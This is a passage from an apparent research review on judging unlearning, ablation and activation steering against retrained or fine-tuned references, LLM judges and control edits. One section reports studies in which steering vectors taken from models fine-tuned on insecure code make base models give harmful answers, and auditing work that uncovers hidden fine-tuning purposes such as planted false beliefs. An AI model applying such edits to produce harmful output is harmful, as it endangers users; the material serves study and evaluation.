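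Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, fitting a new probe each time, and compared the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. Most of the task performance turned out to depend on representations that had looked irrelevant. Refitting a probe takes far less compute than retraining a model, and it can show that a removal failed before anyone interprets the output, although a linear probe still misses non-linear information.

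### New wording and retraining noise

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, examined criteria for comparing models with a retrained reference. They taught nine small open models from five families a set of made-up facts, some to be forgotten and the rest to be kept. They made the reference by repeating the same training without the facts to be forgotten. They used several random seeds, for a total of 45 combinations of model and seed, and applied various unlearning methods to produce 820 candidate models.

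A common criterion is low KL divergence from the retrained model on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung took candidates that met this criterion and asked them for the same facts in new words. On average, the candidates' loss was 2.82 nats lower on the facts they were meant to forget than on facts they had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. The candidates still held the facts and had only stopped producing them in response to the familiar wordings.

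Methods that train directly against the facts to be forgotten were especially prone to failing when the wording changed, and a test with new wording rejected 77–87% of the candidates they produced. Methods that edit weights more broadly removed the facts in any wording, but also damaged facts the model was meant to keep. If a researcher finds a feature with one set of prompts and tests it on similar ones, an activation edit could likewise pass the test but fail on new wording.

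Yang and Yeung also measured retraining noise, which is how much retrained models differ from each other. For one combination in each family, they built the reference three times and compared the losses on individual facts. The 90th percentile of the gap ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. A success criterion should not require an edited model to match one retrained model more closely than a second retrained model would.

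Ignoring this noise can lead to an impossible standard. Yang and Yeung first used fixed thresholds, and only 3 of the 820 candidates met all of them. They then ran the same tests on the retrained reference. Without that comparison, it would have been easy to conclude that unlearning doesn't work.

| Test | Combinations in which the retrained reference passed |
|---|---|
| No sign of the forgotten facts in new wording | 43 of 45 |
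| Loss on the kept facts of at most 0.5 nats | 11 of 45 |
| After relearning the forgotten facts, within 0.5 nats of the original model | 7 of 45 |
| All three | 1 of 45 |

The original model had learned the kept facts and never lost them, yet it met the second threshold in only 4 of 45 combinations. Its median loss on those facts was 1.20 nats, so meeting the threshold required better recall than training had produced. The candidates therefore failed largely because the threshold was too strict.

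Yang and Yeung then measured each candidate relative to the reference, using the family's retraining noise as the tolerance. This time 38 candidates passed, across 15 combinations. But 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen family, which had the noisiest retraining. With the smallest tolerance (0.82 nats) applied to every family, only 4 passed. A noisier reference makes the test easier to pass, so researchers should report the noise along with the result.

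A criterion can also be impossible to fail. The test with new wording compares the ranks of a model's losses on forgotten and never-learned facts. With four facts of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. After correction for up to 20 candidates, a rejection needed a p-value of 1/400 or less, so the test could not have rejected any candidate, however much the candidate remembered. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the smallest possible p-value was 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 candidates.

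Even the improved criterion can miss knowledge that remains in the model. Yang and Yeung left the original model's knowledge intact and subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers it was supposed to forget. This edit passed every output-based test in 12 of 45 combinations. Steering against the same answer tokens in a late layer could have much the same effect, so a match with the retrained model would not show that the steered direction encodes the facts.

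Facts the model never learned can't always substitute for a retrained model, though using them takes almost no work. On TOFU, a public unlearning benchmark, the retrained model's loss on the forgotten facts was only about 0.5 to 2, because it could partly infer them from the style of the remaining ones. Its loss on new, unrelated questions was about 8. If the success criterion had been a loss of about 8 on the forgotten facts, every candidate would have failed, and so would the retrained model.

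### What a comparison can miss

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether an evaluator can detect a removal that has certainly happened. They trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out individual training examples. They tested whether a standard method for identifying training examples could detect, from a model's responses, that a particular example was missing.

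Many of the deletions went undetected. For 7.8% of the examples in one experiment, the evaluator detected the deletion only when it also used activations that have little effect on the output layer. In one case, the signal appeared when Luo and colleagues expanded the evaluator's input from 36 dimensions to 256. The models had not changed, so the earlier miss was due entirely to the measurement.

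If deleting training data does not detectably change a retrained model's outputs, the original model matches the retrained one as well as an edited model does. Before judging an edit, researchers should therefore check that the original model and the retrained reference differ on the chosen measure by more than retraining runs differ from one another.

Partial removal can also look complete. Suppose the task is to delete examples 1 and 2, but an evaluator's score depends only on whether example 1 is gone. The score is high when both are gone and low when examples 3 and 4 are gone instead, so the score seems to work. Testing it on a model trained without examples 1 and 3 would reveal the flaw, because the score would still be high. Similarly, if a model spreads a concept over two features, the comparison edits should include one that removes the first feature and an unrelated one.

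If outputs can miss a difference, the alternative is to compare activations, but then we have to decide how similar they should be. To decide this, *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used ten image classifiers trained without one class of images. It measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products between inputs' activations in one model with those in another. A CKA of 1 means that the two patterns of dot products are the same. The table gives results for some of the methods.

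| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on the other classes | CKA with retrained models, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0.00% | 98.74% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 98.98% | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0.00% | 97.39% | 0.603 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 97.87% | 0.087 |

The second row shows why a control is useful. A correctly retrained model reaches only 0.800, so the realistic target is 0.800, not 1. SCRUB's accuracy is almost identical to the retrained model's, but its activations are less similar to those of the retrained models than the original model's were. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) found a similar mismatch on a much larger set of images. After unlearning 100 classes, every edited model was internally closer to the original than to the retrained model, and the methods ranked differently on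 outputs than on activations.

Yong and colleagues treat a value outside the range of the retrained models as evidence of a mismatch, but they don't treat a value inside the range as proof of forgetting. They also don't say that every purpose requires internal similarity. If a researcher claims only that an edit changes behaviour in a certain way, different activations don't refute the claim. They do matter if the claim is that the edited model works like one that never had the property, or will respond to later training as such a model would.

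### When absence requires something new

An ablation removes something from a model, but leaving data out of training can also make the model learn something it otherwise wouldn't. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which one feature predicts the label on every example. A second feature predicts the label on most examples and the opposite label on a small group where its values are larger. Over the full data, the evidence from the second feature cancels out, so the model learns only the first. Without the small group, the second feature becomes useful, and the retrained model relies on it almost entirely. The group can be an arbitrarily small share of the data.

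No ablation of the original model could reproduce that reference, because the original model doesn't have the second feature. If a researcher correctly identified the first feature and removed it, the model would have neither feature to use and would do worse than the retrained one. A strict comparison would wrongly count this as a failure. Ablation can show how this model behaves without the feature, while retraining shows the model that training would have produced if the feature had been less useful.

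Real image classifiers also gained and lost features when Dolgova and colleagues retrained them without a fifth of their data. The researchers defined a feature as a pattern of responses to a set of images, and looked for patterns that recurred across independently trained models. They then measured how much of the retrained models' features, weighted by strength, had no counterpart in the models produced by each of eight unlearning methods. Models that were missing more did worse when the researchers trained a new output layer on their frozen activations to recognise flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% for the retrained models and 75.5% to 89.7% for the unlearning methods.

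To test whether the missing features caused the loss, they edited the activations. For the SalUn method, which had reached 80.4%, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not. They also had the models relearn from half of the forgotten examples. In that test, restoring missing features while also removing surplus ones brought the models closer to the retrained reference. Removing the surplus ones and adding random features also helped, but less. Researchers have rarely judged activation edits against retrained models, as they did here, and the random control makes the results fairly strong evidence that the specific features matter.

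However, the flower test should not be used alone, because the original model, with nothing removed, scored 89.7% and was closer to the retrained models than any of the unlearning methods.

### Fine-tuned models as a picture of presence

To show presence, researchers fine-tune a model until it has the property and then try to produce the same behaviour in the original by steering. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, worked with models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and averaged the difference in their activations at each layer:

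v = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_base)

They then added three times this vector to the base model at several layers while it processed the prompt and generated its first few tokens. The table shows the percentage of coherent harmful answers on one set of dangerous requests for four of their six models. The last column applies the formula for normalised recovery, with the fine-tuned model as the reference.

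| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Steered | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00 | 19.81 | 23.32 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60 | 21.73 | 57.51 | 2.78 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.88 | 1.92 | 11.18 | −8.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.24 | 0.64 | 20.45 | −11.4 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from. But steering failed to reproduce the fine-tuned model. In the first two models, it raised the rate of harmful answers above the reference's. In the other two, fine-tuning had slightly reduced harmful answers on this test, so the reference did not show the property that steering was meant to reproduce, and the ratio means little.

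The steered answers also differed in content. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B often put irrelevant code into its harmful answers and scored 40.3 out of 100 for this, while the steered model scored 11.4. The steered model answered some requests that the fine-tuned one refused.

The comparison depends heavily on the strength of the edit. In separate tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.32% at strength 1, which adds the average difference as measured. It rose to 37.38% at strength 2.5, then fell to zero at strength 5 because nearly all the text was incoherent. A researcher could probably find a strength in between that gives exactly the fine-tuned model's rate, but the match would show little because the strength was chosen to produce it. A more convincing test would be to set the strength by one measure and then compare the models on others, such as the amount of code or which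 requests they refuse.

The fine-tuned model may also be a poor example of the property. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Translating these averages into words, or steering with them, revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of 91% of the models after asking them at most five questions. Without it, the best agent identified 39%, even with fifty questions.

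They attribute this to all the training examples sharing a subject, which lets a model reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the base model's value. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning text but improved predictions of ordinary text in two out of three models, which suggests that the constant signal was a form of overfitting.

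Using a fine-tuned model as the reference makes steering look better than it is. If fine-tuning shifts every activation the same way, adding a constant vector will reproduce much of the effect. But the match may show only that the vector represents the subject of the training data. A vector from a model fine-tuned on insecure code could represent "code" as much as "harmful". Cao and colleagues provide a useful control, finding that vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable rise in harmful answers.

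Minder and colleagues found few traces or none after broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant. They recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts training data reduced the traces considerably, and with equal parts their agents could no longer reliably work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Some models also learned the intended facts less well, so a researcher who builds a reference this way has to check that it still has the property.

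### Comparisons of edited and fine-tuned models are scarce

Few studies compare steered or ablated models directly with fine-tuned ones. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), for example, examines how steering survives later training, but states that it does not compare steered models with models trained to behave the same way, such as one fine-tuned to give short answers.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, come closer. They trained small weight changes, called adapters, that made three models use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language. If s is the strength of an adapter, the activation on prompt x is approximately

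h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · (rate of change of h with s)

The steering vector was the rate of change averaged over many prompts. The approximation gets worse if the activation doesn't change linearly with s, or if the adapter affects different prompts differently.

Across single styles and combinations, the steered models showed the requested style 46.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method and 79.9% for models with the adapters themselves. The gap between the steered models and those with adapters is hard to interpret because the steering acted on one layer and the adapters on all of them. The score also measures only whether the style is present, not whether a steered model's answers resemble those of the fine-tuned model, so the experiment is more a comparison of methods than a test against a reference.

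Steering may not be able to match a fine-tuned model exactly. A layer adds some function F(x) to its input x. As *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out, fine-tuning F leaves x unchanged, whereas steering the sum changes both parts together. Each method can therefore produce behaviour that the other can't. A steered model may fall short of a fine-tuned one because of this difference, even if the researcher has found the right feature.

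*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) makes a small comparison between ablation and fine-tuning in a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from training examples warning against it. Setting four SAE features to zero while the model ran left the behaviour at 88%, while fine-tuning the model with the same features held at zero reduced it to 0%. The author argues that other pathways compensated for the ablation, and that only a change to the weights could remove the behaviour. This is plausible, but attributing the drop to the four features would also require knowing what the same fine-tuning does without holding them at zero.

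## Using human and automated judgement as the reference

For open-ended text, the only available reference is judgement. A researcher who claims that a feature represents politeness, for example, can't write down the correct output of a steered model, because thousands of different replies to the same email would be polite. A prompted or fine-tuned model can supply examples, but somebody still has to decide whether the steered replies are polite too. A person or a language model (an "LLM judge") therefore reads each output and scores it by a rubric, a written description of what each score means.

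Some claims about open-ended text take less judgement to check than others. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) defines each steering target at three levels. For one personality trait, the model has to express autonomy at the first level, express it through self-directed choices at the second, and include the word "self-authored" at the third. Only a reader can judge whether a text expresses autonomy, but a program can check for the word more reliably than any reader.

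### How AxBench scores a steered answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark whose scoring several later studies have reused. It covers two layers in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from public lists of labels that language models wrote for SAE features. For each concept, the test has four steps:

1. The researchers draw ten ordinary instructions, such as a request to explain natural selection, without regard to the concept.
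2. The steered model answers each instruction at 14 different strengths.
3. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, gives every answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2.
4. The answers to five of the instructions determine the best strength, and the answers to the other five at that strength give the final result.

The concept score measures how well the answer incorporates the concept. The instruction score measures whether the answer relates to the topic of the instruction, and the fluency score measures how natural the text is. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

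overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer that contains the concept and stays on topic but is unreadable might score 2, 2 and 0, which gives 0 overall. An answer that scores 2, 1 and 1 gets 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. The ordinary average is 1.33 for both.

Wu and colleagues separated the scores because, when they asked for a single rating, the judge usually didn't penalize a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. Without a fluency score, a model could score well by producing fragments related to the concept and the instruction. They also had the judge explain each score before giving it, which worked much better than asking for the score alone.

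The overall score is convenient for comparing methods but less so for testing a claim about a feature. A concept score of 0 counts against the claim, whereas a fluency score of 0 may only mean the edit was too strong. A researcher testing a feature should therefore report all three scores.

### How the methods ranked, and what has changed

The table gives average overall scores, out of 2, for some of the methods.

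| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompting, with a prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuned edits to activations (LoReFT) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuned adapters (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| One direction trained both to detect and to steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.165 |

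The SAE result may arise because the features are poor at controlling text or because their labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that labels are part of the problem, because automatic labelling tends to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. They also tried choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept in labelled text. This feature was much better at detection but slightly worse at steering, where it scored 0.157.

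Later methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept, scores 0.917 on the public *AxBench* leaderboard. That average covers only two of the four layers, and prompting scores 0.903 on the same two. Filtering the SAE features raised their score on Gemma-2-9B from about 0.17 to 0.508, still less than half of prompting's score on that model.

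Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a particular tag and inactive on others. SAE steering then came close to the LoRA score but stayed below prompting. Part of the improvement came from the choice of features, since features chosen this way steered better than random ones even when both kept their original labels. The result is good evidence that some SAE features control what their labels describe, but it doesn't show that a typical feature does, because the procedure keeps only the best matches.

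The ranking also depends on the task. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept but worse at removing toxicity. Steering was also much less effective on models trained to follow instructions than on their base versions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested a wider range of side effects and found that no activation method was more effective than prompting without doing more damage.

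The specificity of the target matters even more. On Gemma-2-9B, Xu and colleagues scored outputs from 0 to 4 and combined the scores as AxBench does. For the broadest personality targets, steering along a difference of averages scored 3.10 and prompting scored 2.99. When the target was an exact word, steering scored 0.05 and prompting scored 3.17. That failure would refute a claim that the direction controls the word "self-authored", but not a claim that it controls autonomy, which doesn't imply that the word will appear. The rubric therefore has to match the claim's specificity.

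Xu and colleagues also scored the unsteered model as a baseline. It scored 1.61 on the broadest sentiment targets and 0.58 on the broadest personality targets, so a steered score of 2 would be a small change for sentiment but a large one for personality.

### How well judges and people agree

An LLM judge is a usable reference only if its scores resemble those of careful readers. To test this, Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing where each one came from, and compared their scores with those of a judge using the same three-point scale. They measured agreement with linear kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which counts a two-point disagreement twice as much as a one-point disagreement. For comparison, the raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.82 on 30 further texts that all of them scored.

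| Criterion | Kappa | Same score | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing toxicity (200 texts) | 0.856 | 86% | 0% |
| Adding a concept | 0.779 | 84% | 5% |
| Fluency | 0.620 | 85% | 1% |
| Following the instruction | 0.456 | 69% | 4% |

People and the judge gave the same score about as often for fluency as for adding a concept, but kappa is lower for fluency, probably because most of the texts were fluent. When nearly every text deserves the same score, two raters will often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. A high percentage of matching scores can therefore be misleading on its own.

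Agreement on instructions was weak mainly because of 176 cases in which the judge gave a 2 and the human rater gave a 1. Apart from these cases, agreement was close to the level for the other criteria. Many resembled a response to "Explain a belief" that defined the word "belief" without explaining any particular belief. AxBench's rubric requires only that an answer relate to the instruction's topic, and under that wording such a definition deserves a 2. The judge and the raters disagreed about what the criterion meant, so a clearer rubric would help more than a better judge.

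Agreement can also vary with the concept. Xu and colleagues warn that an LLM judge may give too much or too little credit for meeting a very specific target. This is another reason to use a program to check for an exact word.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered a model to write requests the way human users do. Thirty people rated 200 of these requests, with six ratings for each. The correlation between their average rating and the automated judge's was 0.798 for brevity but only 0.439 for informality. The raters also agreed with each other least about informality, so the low correlation may be due more to the concept being hard to rate consistently than to a flaw in the judge.

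### What agreement with people does and doesn't show

Agreement with human raters shows that a judge applies a rubric much as people do, but not that the rubric measures what the claim predicts or that the judge will work equally well on other texts. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, the correlation between a judge and three human raters was 0.575 for image generation, but only 0.171 for writing outreach messages and 0.156 for inventing acronyms.

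A judge's scores can also correlate highly with people's ratings while being consistently higher or lower. In the study of simulated users, people's average rating rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at the highest strength, on a scale from 1 to 5, while the judge's average rose from 1.63 to 3.39. The overall correlation was 0.80. If the success criterion had been an average of at least 3.5, the steering would have passed with the human raters and failed with the judge. Researchers who use a fixed threshold therefore need to have people and the judge score the same texts, then adjust the threshold for any difference.

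Conversely, a correlation can be low because the texts are too similar. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered three models to use analogies, and 15 people rated the results. The correlation between their ratings and the judge's was 0.807 for Qwen-2.5-14B but 0.502 for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering had little effect on the Llama model, so the raters had only small differences to rank. A sample for checking a judge against human raters should include clear successes, clear failures and borderline cases.

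Many studies need only a ranking of methods, which is easier to confirm than individual scores. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 people rated 296 responses by the AxBench rubric and ranked five methods in the same order as the automated judge, even though the judge was stricter about fluency. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), the researchers compared pairs of outputs themselves. Their preferences broadly matched the judge's but showed smaller margins between methods. A judge may therefore exaggerate the best method's advantage even if it identifies that method correctly.

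The number of human raters matters too. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that a judge's labels matched a human's 94% of the time, but only one person did the labelling, so we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed.

*MetaSteer* (2026) raises the concern that a single model often both generates and judges the outputs in steering research. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples used to train the supervised methods and then judged the results. Methods that learned to imitate its writing may have had an advantage over SAE features, which didn't learn from those examples. *MetaSteer* compared GPT-4o-mini with one human annotator on 50 outputs and found agreement of about 0.70. This supports the scores in general, but the sample is too small to rule out that the judge favors particular methods. Using a judge from a different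 model family would address the problem more directly.

Simple text statistics provide a partial check on both human and automated judgement. Many studies measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. Macocco and colleagues found perplexity unreliable because endless repetition is also easy to predict. The share of distinct words in a text, which falls as repetition increases, matched the automated judge's fluency scores more closely than perplexity did.

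### Judging features instead of outputs

People can also judge the features themselves and then test their judgement by editing the model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person removes the features of a classifier that they judge irrelevant to its task.

The researchers trained classifiers on short biographies to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The procedure had four steps:

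1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data. There were 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B.
2. Inspect each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to a person's profession. The researchers rejected 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features.
3. Set the rejected features to zero.
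4. Retrain the classifier's last layer on the original, biased data.

The table shows the results for Pythia-70M in per cent. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, and 50% means the answers don't depend on gender. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
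| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| 55 rejected features removed (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender accuracy removed | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After retraining, the classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT used none. On Gemma-2-2B, removing the features raised profession accuracy from 67.7% to only 76.0%, but retraining then raised it to 95.0%. The researchers couldn't apply SHIFT to individual neurons because they could interpret hardly any of them.

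The design is stronger than a rating study because people choose the features but don't judge the result. Accuracy on the balanced data shows whether they chose well.

However, the comparisons in the table are less demanding than they look. Removing random features had almost no effect, presumably because most features in a large dictionary don't affect this task. A harder comparison would remove 55 features chosen at random from the 67 that do.

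*Sparse Feature Circuits* concludes that people's choices of features were optimal or nearly so, because they worked as well as a selection made using the balanced data. But any two selections of 55 features from the same 67 share at least 43, so similar results were likely. The experiment also tests the rejected features as a group, so it supports the claim that together they carried most of the gender information, but some of the 55 individual judgements could still be wrong.

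### Misleading verdicts and their remedies

A judge may reward an answer for mentioning a concept when the claim is that the model uses it. Under AxBench's rubric, the judge looks only for the concept and ignores grammar and logical coherence. This works for a topic such as baseball but is a poor test of a trait such as politeness. If steering along a supposed politeness direction produces a rude email about politeness, the email could get a high concept score, and the claim would wrongly pass. The rubric should state whether a mention counts. The researcher can then test the judge on a rude text about politeness and a polite text that never uses the word. If the judge scores the rude text higher, the rubric should be revised.

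Raters are also likely to find what a label leads them to expect. Someone who knows that a feature's label is "references to coffee" may count a passage about roasted beans as a success. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that people's evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance.

The usual remedy is blinding. When that study checked its judge, the human raters didn't know which model had helped with the work, what the model's users had been told about it, or how the judge had scored the work. Raters of steered text should likewise not know the steering method, its strength, or whether the text was steered.

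Raters can't be blinded to a concept they have to score. One solution is to have them score each text against the true label and several unrelated ones, and to count only the difference. Another is to show them steered and unsteered texts in random order, without a label, and ask what distinguishes the two sets. A second person can then try to match the descriptions to a list of labels. The researchers who judged SHIFT's features had designed the experiment, so they knew that gender was the unwanted signal. Judgements from people who didn't know this would be more convincing.

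The opposite error is to mark a real effect as a failure because it isn't the expected one. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's judge had given a concept score of 0 to several outputs whose topic was close to the feature's label or even matched it. They suggest adding examples of correct scoring to the judge's prompt. This should help when the label is right and the judge misses the match.

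Sometimes a feature's label is slightly wrong. Wu and colleagues show an answer from a model steered with an SAE feature whose label mentions positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. Asked to explain natural selection, the model called it "a resounding success" and praised the enthusiasm of the participants. The feature may represent write-ups of successful events, in which case a low score would be evidence against the label but not against the feature's influence on the text. Raters who describe the output before they see the label can reveal such cases. The researcher should then test the revised label on new prompts, because a label written to fit a set of outputs will match those outputs.

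Better raters and rubrics can't rule out that a model produced convincing text by the wrong mechanism. A reader who sees only the text can't distinguish the lens edits that made a model mention yoga from an edit to the model's own concept of yoga. To rule out a wrong mechanism for a politeness feature, a researcher also has to show that the feature is active when the unedited model replies politely, and that removing it in those cases makes the replies less polite.

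## Using control edits to test specificity and side effects

If steering along a supposed politeness direction makes a model's replies politer, the direction may represent politeness, or any edit of that size might make the model use stock courtesies. Researchers can't tell which from the replies alone, so they need control edits, which disturb the model in a comparable way without targeting the claimed feature. If the controls make the replies just as polite, the effect isn't specific to the feature.

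### A ladder of controls

The table lists five controls, from the most lenient to the strictest.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The unedited model | The model behaved this way anyway | Any edit would do |
| The SAE's copy with no feature changed | Errors in the copy caused the change | Changing any feature would do |
| Random features or directions | Any edit of this size would do | Any edit along heavily used directions would do |
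| Random directions in the main activation subspace | Any push along the directions in which activations vary most would do | The examples and the procedure would do, whatever the labels |
| Directions rebuilt from the same data with shuffled signs | The labels make no difference | Something else differs consistently between the two sets of examples |

When an edit replaces activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the control is to run the model on the unedited reconstruction. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran GPT-2 small on unedited reconstructions and measured each feature's effect relative to that baseline. If the unedited reconstruction lowers the logit advantage of "are" by 0.3, and a reconstruction without the plural feature lowers it by 0.4, the feature accounts for only 0.1 of the drop.

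Random controls can also test the dictionary itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs that keep some of their parameters at random starting values. Groups of five features from the partly random SAEs predicted concepts only 3–8% worse than groups from ordinary SAEs. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the model's own features.

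An edit along a random direction can also change the outcome under study. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of that outcome by 6.6 percentage points, and by 7.8 points at double the strength. The real direction had a far larger effect, but testing a single random direction can't show how widely random effects vary.

A random direction can also be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an effect of 0.544 for a target direction in a Qwen model and 0.175 for a random direction of equal length. But three structured comparison directions, also of equal length, had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. A researcher who tested only the random control would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the target direction.

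One reason random directions make weak controls is that, in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction the model uses. For a fairer comparison, researchers can use a random combination of the few directions along which activations vary most.

The strictest control reuses the data behind the real direction. Researchers often build a steering direction from pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. If d_i is the difference between the two activations in pair i, the real direction is the average of the d_i. The control reverses some of the differences at random before averaging:

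v_shuffled = (1/n)(ε_1 d_1 + ε_2 d_2 + … + ε_n d_n)

A coin toss decides whether each ε_i is +1 or −1. The examples and the procedure stay the same, but the labels no longer mean anything.

### Equal length is not an equal dose

Researchers usually give a control direction the same length as the real one. This ensures that both edits move the activation equally far, but not that they change the model's predictions equally. A small edit along one direction may affect later layers much more than a large edit along another.

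Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match edits by their effect on neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the behaviour. The dose κ is the average KL divergence between the model's predictions on these prompts with and without the edit. For a small edit of strength c along direction v,

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Here F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a change in each direction. Suppose two directions of length 1 have vᵀFv values of 0.02 and 0.50. At strength 1, their doses are 0.01 and 0.25, a 25-fold difference. Strengths of 3.16 and 0.63, respectively, bring both doses to 0.10.

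The effect of the edit on a behaviour score s is then approximately

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

where ∇s points in the direction that raises the score fastest. With κ fixed, √(2κ) is the same for every direction. Any difference in effect comes from the remaining fraction, which measures how much of a direction's disturbance goes into the behaviour. That is what a test of specificity should compare.

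Researchers can't tune the strength to get the result they want, because it depends only on neutral prompts. But the doses match only for those prompts and at that strength, since the approximation breaks down for large edits.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used equal-length, equal-KL and shuffled controls on 109 steering settings, covering four models and seven behaviours such as flattery and refusal. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the average change for each kind of control was close to zero. This is broad evidence that the directions matter. However, an average near zero is unsurprising for the shuffled controls, because a shuffled direction is as likely to point away from the target as towards it, and large individual effects can cancel out.

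### SteerCheck

Luo, Liang and Xuan built a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong, and measured how far it shifted the model towards the right answer on 128 two-choice questions. They then tested 960 control directions individually, 320 of each of three kinds, at nearly the same dose (κ between 0.09 and 0.11).

Their success criterion, set in advance, was that the real direction had to beat each kind of control on both its average effect and its seventh-smallest effect, at p < 0.01 after correction. The seventh-smallest effect was included to catch cases where steering backfired on some prompts despite a good average. The average effect was 4.23. The last column of the table uses the cosine between a control and the real direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

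| Control directions | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the real direction | Corrected p | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The direction's average effect passed against the first two kinds of control but failed against the shuffled ones. Its seventh-smallest effect failed against all three. That effect was −1.50, so steering pushed the model the wrong way on at least seven questions. Luo and colleagues don't know how readily this part of the test would detect a good direction, so they treat failing it as inconclusive.

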